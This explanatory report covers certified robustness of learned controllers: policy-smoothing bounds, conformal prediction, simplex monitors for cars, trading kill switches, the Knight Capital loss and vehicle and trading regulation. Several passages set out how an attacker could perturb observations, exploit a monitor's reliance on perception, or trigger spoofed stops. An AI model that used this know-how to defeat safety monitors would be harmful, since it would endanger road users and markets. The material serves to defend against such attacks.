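An attacker can interfere with a controller many times. If a car brakes suddenly, for example, an attacker who knows the true gap to the car ahead can infer that the added noise probably made it look smaller, and choose the next disturbance accordingly. The proof for single images doesn't cover this case, because it requires that the attacker's change not depend on the noise.

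Guarantees for single steps are hard to combine into one for a whole drive. If the guarantee fails at one step out of 200, the car may enter a state that the guarantees for later steps do not cover. Requiring every action to stay the same when the input is perturbed is also stricter than necessary. In the video game Pong, for example, a wrong move matters little while the ball is far away.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, therefore certify the result of a whole episode. Their policy adds fresh noise to each observation and acts on that single noisy copy, without a vote. The attacker adds a disturbance $\epsilon_t$ to the observation at each step $t$ and can divide a total budget $B$ among the steps in any way:

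$$\sqrt{\sum_t\|\epsilon_t\|^2}\le B$$

If the smoothed policy succeeds with probability at least $p$ when nobody attacks, its probability of success under attack is at least

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{B}{\sigma}\Big)$$

This is the worst-case formula for a single image, with $B$ in place of $\|\delta\|$. Kumar and colleagues proved that the bound is no lower for an attacker who reacts at every step than for one who spends the whole budget on the first observation.

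With $p=0.99$ and $\sigma=0.2$, the guaranteed probability of success is 90.8% for a budget of 0.2, 62.8% for 0.4 and 25.0% for 0.6. The same formula gives a lower bound on average reward. In Cartpole, the policy balances a pole on a moving cart and earns one point for each step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 200. The average reward is the sum of the probabilities that the pole is still up at each of the 200 steps. If the policy lasts all 200 steps in 99% of runs without an attack, its certified average for a budget of 0.4 is at least $200\times0.628$, or about 126.

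The researchers tested the method on Cartpole, on a car that has to climb a hill, and on the video games Pong and Freeway. They calculated each bound from 10,000 episodes, with 95% confidence. In Cartpole and a one-round version of Pong, the certified average reward exceeded what an undefended policy earned under attack. Attacks on the smoothed policies did much less harm than the bounds allowed, but this may only mean that the attacks were weak.

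The method failed on a full game of Pong, which lasts until one side has 21 points, because the bound assumes that a disturbance can ruin everything that follows. Long drives would cause a similar problem. To disturb every observation by $e$ for $T$ steps, an attacker needs a budget of $e\sqrt{T}$. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour, so even a constant disturbance of 0.01 requires a budget of 1.9. With the noise and success rate in the example, the guaranteed probability of success at that budget would be almost zero.

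Certifying a very low failure rate also takes many simulations. Suppose a carmaker wants to guarantee at most one crash in a million drives against an attacker whose budget equals $\sigma$. The formula requires a crash rate of at most 4.4 in a billion drives without attacks. To show this with 95% confidence, the carmaker would need nearly 700 million simulated drives without a crash.

The budget covers only false observations, so a certificate of this kind would not cover a driver who brakes at an awkward moment, because braking changes the true gap. It also would not have covered the attackers who beat KataGo, because they falsified nothing.

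### Raising the certified reward

*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 paper, calculates tighter lower bounds for the same kind of policy. The improvement was greatest for large budgets, especially in Freeway, and shrank as the noise increased.

Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, changed the training instead. They note that under existing methods, certified rewards fell rapidly to zero as the attacker's budget grew, and were well below what the same policy could earn without noise. When a policy rates its best two actions almost equally, a small disturbance can reverse their order. Their method widens that gap, while a second network, trained in the usual way, keeps the policy's choices sensible. They tested it on Cartpole, three video games and a highway simulator in which the policy observes the movements of nearby cars. It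 certified higher rewards than the earlier training methods on the highway at every noise level, and up to twice as much in one version of Cartpole. The gains in the video games were smaller. Highway training took 13.8 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 7.0 for ordinary training with noise.

A high average reward can hide a rare disaster. Suppose one controller always earns 10 points, while another earns 11 in 99% of runs and loses 89 in the rest. Both average 10. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify a measure that separates them:

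$$\frac1\beta\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta S}\big],\qquad \beta<0$$

Here $S$ is the total reward, and a more negative $\beta$ penalises bad outcomes more heavily. With $\beta=-0.1$, the first controller still scores 10 but the second scores −43.

Training policies to avoid risk generally raised their certified bounds, even for ordinary average reward, but too much caution lowered them. In a simulated lunar landing, the bounds improved as the $\beta$ used in training went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. The reason may be the same as in a simple maintenance problem. There, a cautious policy repairs a machine early, so a small error in the observed wear is less likely to change its decision, but an extremely cautious policy pays for many unnecessary repairs.

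These experiments were small, and the calculation assumes that the attacker alters only the first observation. Kumar and colleagues proved that such an attacker is the worst case for their own bound. Li, Panda and Xiang assume the same for their risk measure without proving it.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* attaches a range to each of a network's predictions and guarantees how often the range will contain the true value. Suppose a network estimates the distance to the car ahead. The developer collects 999 new cases with known distances, calculates the error in each, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. If the 950th is 1.8 metres, the range for the next estimate extends 1.8 metres either side of it.

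The guarantee requires the 999 old cases and the next one to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. The next error is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the sorted list, and it has at least a 95% chance of being among the first 950. In general, for $n$ old cases and the $k$-th smallest error $q_k$,

$$P(\text{next error}\le q_k)\ge\frac{k}{n+1}$$

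This probability is called the *coverage*. It holds for any network, however large or inaccurate, although a worse network will have wider ranges.

Coverage is an average over all situations. If 5% of driving takes place at night, the ranges could contain the true distance 96.8% of the time by day and only 60% at night, and overall coverage would still be 95%. At that level, a car that makes ten estimates a second would miss the true distance once every two seconds on average. To limit such errors to one in a million estimates, the developer would need at least 999,999 old cases, and the range would have to be as wide as the largest error among them.

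An attacker breaks exchangeability by choosing the next case. If a certain pattern on the back of a truck causes a 30-metre error, the attacker can show the car that pattern every time. Coverage against that attacker is then zero, even though the developer correctly calculated 95% coverage for ordinary traffic.

Market changes can break this kind of guarantee even without an attack. Suppose a trading firm calculates price ranges with 95% coverage in a calm year, when its prediction errors follow a normal distribution. If a crisis makes the errors three times as large, those ranges will contain the true price only about 49% of the time. The firm can recalculate them from recent data, but it will be trading on the wrong ranges until enough new data arrives. Its own orders can also move prices away from the pattern in the old data.

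Conformal prediction can also help check a network over a set of allowed inputs $X$. A program draws random inputs from $X$, runs the network on them, and calculates a range for the output on another random input. Exchangeability is easy to ensure here because the program draws every input the same way. NNV, a tool in the 2025 verification contest, includes a method based on conformal prediction alongside its exact and approximate proofs. Kaulen and colleagues report that this method scales better to larger networks and inputs but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

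The contest's scoring also rewards claims that are less certain than a safety engineer should accept. A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a tool gains on average by declaring a network safe whenever that is more than 93.75% likely to be true.

### Which chances an attacker can change

In randomized smoothing, the 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate comes from noise that the certifying program draws. An attacker who cannot predict or alter that noise cannot affect this chance. The developer can also reduce it by using more noisy copies of the input. When the classifier gives the same answer for every copy, lowering the chance from one in a thousand to one in a million takes only twice as many copies to certify the same radius.

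In the distance example, the 5% chance of error depends on which situations the car meets, and an attacker can choose those situations. Collecting more ordinary cases would make the developer's estimate for ordinary traffic more reliable, but would not limit how often an attacker could cause an error.

Reward certificates for policies depend on both sources of chance. The policy draws its own noise, and the proof covers an attacker who reacts to that noise. But the success rate $p$ comes from simulated episodes, so it also depends on how often the simulator produces difficult situations. Suppose $p$ is 0.99 in ordinary traffic but only 0.6 in a situation that another driver can create. With $B$ and $\sigma$ both 0.2, creating that situation lowers the guaranteed probability of success from 90.8% to 22.8%, even though the attacker stays within the budget for false observations.

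## Safeguards outside the network and what regulators accept

Engineers can limit the harm a network does without proving anything about the network itself. They add a separate safeguard that is simple enough to check, such as a controller that only brakes or a program that only rejects oversized orders. They then have to prove only that the safeguard works, however large the network is.

### A simple controller in reserve

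The *simplex architecture* combines a learned controller with a backup controller and a monitor. The learned controller acts most of the time. The backup is less capable, but engineers can prove that it keeps the system safe if it takes over in any state within a known set, the *recoverable set*. The monitor checks the state at short intervals and gives control to the backup when the system nears the edge of that set.

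Suppose a car is travelling at speed $v$ towards a stationary obstacle $x$ metres away, and the backup brakes at a rate $b$. The backup needs $v^2/2b$ metres to stop, so the recoverable set contains every state with at least that much room. The monitor has to intervene slightly earlier, because the learned controller could accelerate at up to $a$ during the $\tau$ seconds before the next check. It therefore leaves the learned controller in charge only if

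$$x\ \ge\ v\tau+\tfrac12 a\tau^2+\frac{(v+a\tau)^2}{2b}$$

This is the RSS safe distance when the car in front is stationary. At 15 m/s, with $a=2$ m/s², $b=6$ m/s² and ten checks a second, the backup has to take control 20.8 metres from the obstacle. With one check a second, it would have to take control at 40.1 metres.

A proof that the whole arrangement is safe has to establish three statements:

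1. The recoverable set contains no state in which harm has already occurred.
2. From any state in the set, the backup keeps the system in the set, whatever disturbance in $D$ occurs.
3. Whenever the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge, the system stays in the set until the backup can take over, whatever the learned controller does.

A barrier certificate for the backup can establish the first two. The third treats the network's output as one more disturbance, limited only by what the engine, brakes and steering can do. The proof therefore holds for a network of any size, including one that an attacker has fooled completely. As long as the model and the monitor's readings are right, the attacker could make the car brake too often but could not make it hit the obstacle.

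The monitor also needs time to compute. Henzinger and colleagues worked out how far ahead it must look. Suppose it observes the system every $\varepsilon$ seconds and finishes each check within $\varepsilon$ seconds. The result of one check has to remain valid until the next result arrives, up to $2\varepsilon$ seconds after the observation. It must also leave a time $h$ for the safe response, such as stopping the car. The monitor therefore has to enclose every state the system could reach in the next

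$$2\varepsilon+h$$

seconds. The car in the example takes 2.5 seconds to stop, so a monitor that observes it every 0.1 seconds must look 2.7 seconds ahead.

Looking a few seconds ahead is much easier than verifying every state in advance. For the quadrotor's 12 variables, a single path may need only about 100 points, compared with $10^{24}$ for the whole range. The exact path is uncertain, so the monitor has to check a region around it. Henzinger and colleagues tested their monitor on a simulated satellite approaching another spacecraft, and it detected violations with little extra computation. However, the developer may discover a fault in the certificate only while the system is running, when the backup has to handle it.

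### Where the arrangement breaks

The monitor can act only on what it detects. Suppose a pedestrian is standing 15 metres ahead, but the perception network misses them and reports a parked car at 60 metres as the nearest obstacle. A monitor that uses the same object list will leave the learned controller in charge. The proof is valid, but it depends on the reported distance being correct. Intervening earlier can allow for small errors in distance, but not for an object missing from the list.

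A monitor with its own sensors is safer, and its task can be easier than the main perception system's because it only has to detect that something solid is in the way, not identify whether it is a pedestrian or a bin. End-to-end networks make separate sensing more important, because they may not produce a list of objects for a monitor to use. Sifakis sees a gradual move away from these networks towards designs with separate parts, which should make monitors easier to add.

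Stopping on a road is also not always safe, because braking hard can cause a collision with the car behind, as Liu and colleagues point out. If that car is 10 metres back at the same 15 m/s, and its driver takes a second to react and then brakes equally hard, it will hit the first car at a relative speed of 6 m/s. The manoeuvre would still count as a success under a proof that covers only what lies ahead. To cover the car behind, the engineer has to assume limits on how closely people follow and how long they take to react, and many drivers break such limits every day.

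Even after a car has stopped, its next move can cause harm. Liu and colleagues mention a Cruise robotaxi that hit a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Pulling over is usually safer than blocking a lane, but the software had not recognised that she was underneath the car.

A backup can also give an attacker a new target. Someone who makes the monitor detect obstacles that aren't there could stop many cars at once and block the streets, without causing any of the collisions that the proof rules out.

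### Limits on a trading program

A trading firm can put a similar barrier between its program and the exchange. The barrier checks the firm's own orders, so unlike a car's monitor, it doesn't depend on perception that an outsider could fool.

| Control | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Order size | Reject any order for more than 5,000 shares | Thousands of small orders |
| Order price | Reject orders more than 5% from the latest price | A price that moves in small steps |
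| Order rate | Send at most 100 orders a second | Slow, steady losses |
| Position | Hold at most 50,000 shares, counting open orders | A sudden change in price |
| Loss | Stop after losing $50,000 | Further losses on what the firm still holds |
| Kill switch | Cancel all open orders and block new ones | Positions already held |

Controls that use market prices are easier to manipulate than those that use only the firm's orders. An attacker who moves the latest price also moves the price range in which the firm's program may trade. An attacker could also remove a competitor's program from the market for the day by pushing it to its loss limit.

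A firm that stops its trading program can still lose money on whatever the program bought. Suppose a program plans to buy $5 million of shares in one company and sell $5 million of borrowed shares in a similar company. If both prices fall by 5%, the gain on the borrowed shares roughly cancels the loss on the purchased ones. If a kill switch stops the program after the purchase but before the sale, the same fall costs the firm $250,000. A backup program could sell the purchased shares, but selling quickly lowers their price, and many firms doing so together could start a crash. A firm is completely safe only when it holds no positions, and it may be unable to close them all in time.

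US exchanges pause trading in a share if its price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band around its average over the previous five minutes. For large companies, the band usually extends 5% above and below that average. A price that falls steadily by 1% a minute stays only about 3% below the average, so it can lose about 10% in ten minutes without causing a pause. Wang and Saxena simulated crashes after a false headline, and this pause never started, whereas controls on each agent prevented the crashes. A separate rule normally stops all US share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day. A pause gives people time to check whether a story is false, but traders keep their positions and the price may fall again when trading resumes.

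### The Knight Capital loss

On 1 August 2012, a software deployment error at the US broker Knight Capital led to 45 minutes of uncontrolled trading and a loss of more than $460 million. There was no attacker, and the program that failed was an ordinary order router that didn't use machine learning. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), published by the US market regulator, the SEC, traces the loss to a series of small mistakes.

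The router divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

In July 2012, Knight's programmers wrote new code that reused the setting that once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied this code to seven of the router's servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. When trading opened on 1 August, the setting started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. That server kept sending orders because it no longer counted how many shares it had traded.

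Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. In 37 of those stocks, the price moved by more than 10%, and Knight's trades made up more than half the volume. The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so nearly all of them would have passed a limit on the size of individual orders.

Knight's staff had chances to prevent or limit the loss. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. After trading began, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made the old function start on those servers too.

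The firm also had limits that did not automatically block orders. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it had no effect on the router. A monitoring screen showed positions without showing the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Another control capped the price of each order, but did not apply to orders received before the market opened, including these 212.

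An automatic $2 million limit on Knight's positions would have greatly reduced its loss. Knight ended with about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning them. Its positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so they would have reached the limit in under a second. If the loss had stayed proportional to the size of the positions, it would have been about $140,000. Such a limit works just as well against an attacker, because it blocks orders regardless of why the program sent them.

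### What vehicle regulators require

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards and can sell them without prior approval from NHTSA. Most of those standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags and do not measure how well software drives, so the system relies on the manufacturer's own testing before a sale. After a sale, NHTSA can investigate defects and require recalls, as it did with Waymo.

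Other countries require approval before sale. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's procedures for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules, in two versions. According to Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, UN Regulation No. 185 is binding on countries that approve vehicles before sale, such as Japan, South Korea and the members of the EU. These countries also accept one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has much the same content for countries such as the United States, Canada and China, but each of them decides whether and how to put it into national law. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that an official told AFP he expected the rules to take effect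 in January 2027.

The rules require an automated vehicle to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". To demonstrate this, the manufacturer submits a *safety case*. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes this as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Manufacturers must also have an audited system for managing safety and must keep monitoring their vehicles after sale. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* adds that they must show that their test methods, including their simulators, are credible.

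The rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass or fail criteria, according to one of the drafting group's chairs in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Proposed guidance, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, lets manufacturers explain how they apply the standard of a careful driver and does not presume that any one approach is better. One manufacturer might compare its software with a mathematical model of a driver and another with a list of behaviours expected of good drivers, so two vehicles could pass on quite different evidence.

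A careful driver is a sensible benchmark for how well a car should withstand attacks. The car should recognize a stop sign with a few stickers on it, as a careful driver would, but it doesn't have to avoid a brick dropped from a bridge, since nobody could. However, manufacturers support the claim that a car meets this benchmark mainly with tests, and a car that passes them could still be fooled by an attack that wouldn't fool a careful driver.

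According to Mondaq, the rules also prohibit AI that modifies itself. This helps regulators, because the software on the road stays the same as the software in the safety case until the manufacturer updates it. But it also gives an attacker a fixed target to study, as the frozen copies of KataGo did.

Manufacturers can use several standards to build their safety cases. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a camera works properly but the software misses a pedestrian in low sun. Developers who follow it reduce the risk from situations they know could cause such hazards and search for ones they don't know about. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI components in road vehicles, including the data used to train them. Assessors can use UL 4600 to judge the whole safety case. It lists topics the case should address but doesn't set a required crash rate.

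ISO 21448 leaves deliberate attacks to cybersecurity standards, which mostly concern people who tamper with a vehicle's systems. A hostile driver who brakes at a calculated moment does not tamper with them, so a manufacturer could follow both kinds of standard without considering that driver. In a related criticism, Liu and colleagues argue that these standards concentrate on the vehicle and its faults and pay too little attention to how it affects the traffic around it.

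### What trading regulators require

The main US rule on automated orders is SEC Rule 15c3-5. It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, including those who let customers use that access (SEC, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, 2010). *§ 240.15c3–5* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital limits. The controls must also check orders, both individually and over a short period, and reject any that are too large, badly priced or apparently duplicated. The broker must control the financial limits directly, review them at least once a year, and have its chief executive certify them.

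The broker chooses the limits, which only have to be "appropriate", and the controls only have to be "reasonably designed". The rule does not require the broker to prove anything about the trading program itself. This is a weakness if the program can lose money within its limits, but it also makes the rule easy to apply to a learned program that nobody can verify. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, describes periodic testing of the controls as the basis for the chief executive's certificate.

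The EU's RTS 6, a technical standard for firms that trade by algorithm, requires them to test a program before they use it and show that it doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. Each year they must also test their systems with twice the peak number of messages and twice the peak trading volume of the previous six months. They need limits on the price, value and volume of orders, a kill function that cancels open orders, and staff who monitor trading in real time.

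The requirement not to contribute to disorderly trading comes closest to a worst-case property, but a firm can only test it against simulated or past markets. Doubling the volume tests capacity, but a program could handle twice as many messages without delay and still sell at the worst moment because of a few misleading orders.

Officials have become more concerned about AI agents that trade. Wang and Saxena report that the Bank of England publicly warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could cause a market meltdown. In June 2026, Democrats on a committee of the US House of Representatives sent the SEC's chairman 13 questions about agents that make similar decisions and follow one another. Neither the warning nor the questions oblige firms to do anything. In a survey that Wang and Saxena cite, 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting the models' failures,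 which may explain the officials' concern.

None of the following rules and standards requires proof that a system is safe for every allowed input:

| Rule or standard | Testing | Process | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal vehicle rules | Manufacturer's own tests | Self-certification, then investigation and recalls | Mostly on equipment |
| UN Regulation 185 and GTR 26 | Simulation, track and road | Safety case, audits, monitoring | Few fixed ones |
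| ISO 21448 | Known situations and a search for unknown ones | Analysis of hazards | Developer sets acceptable risk |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components | Management of data and development | Developer sets them |
| UL 4600 | As evidence in the safety case | Assessment of the whole argument | Developer sets and tracks them |
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | Regular review of controls | Written procedures, yearly certificate | Credit, capital, price and size |
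| RTS 6 | Before use, and yearly under heavy load | Yearly self-assessment, live monitoring | Price, value, volume and messages |

### The argument over safety cases

The best reason to use safety cases is that no single kind of evidence covers a whole vehicle. A manufacturer can prove that its backup controller stops in time, test how often its sensors miss an obstacle, and use road data to estimate how closely drivers follow the car ahead. A safety case combines these results and states what each is meant to support, so a critic can challenge a particular step. It can also cover new designs that a fixed set of tests was not written for. Manufacturers also know fixed tests in advance and can train their software to pass them.

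Critics can reply that a well-organised argument may still rest on an unproved assumption. Suppose a developer wants to show that dangerous failures occur at most once in 100 million hours, the rate that Sifakis considers necessary. Tests suggest that the network makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and that the monitor misses one error in 10,000. Multiplying the two gives the required rate, but this is valid only if the network's and monitor's errors are independent, as in the claim about RSS's two sensing systems. If 1% of the network's errors occur in scenes that also blind the monitor, the true rate is about one in a million hours, a hundred times too high, even if both measurements are accurate for typical errors.

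Knight's compliance staff missed such a gap when they reviewed the firm's controls before the loss and concluded that the controls satisfied Rule 15c3-5. According to the SEC, the staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The firm had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk used test data in live trading, and had fixed only that particular problem.

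The SEC (2013) said its case against Knight, which settled for $12 million, was its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty came after the loss, and the review that might have prevented the loss was Knight's own. Independent assessors are more likely to question a developer's assumptions, and the UN rules require audits. But an auditor who only checks that the manufacturer followed its procedures could repeat Knight's mistake. A stronger audit would include people who try to break the system, with access to its software and enough time to search for flaws.

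In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, which represents motoring organisations, calls the UN rules a beginning rather than final confirmation that the technology is safe. That description is fair, because an approval under the rules would show that a manufacturer had made a reasoned case and an authority had accepted it, but the strength of the case would depend on assumptions that nobody had been able to test.
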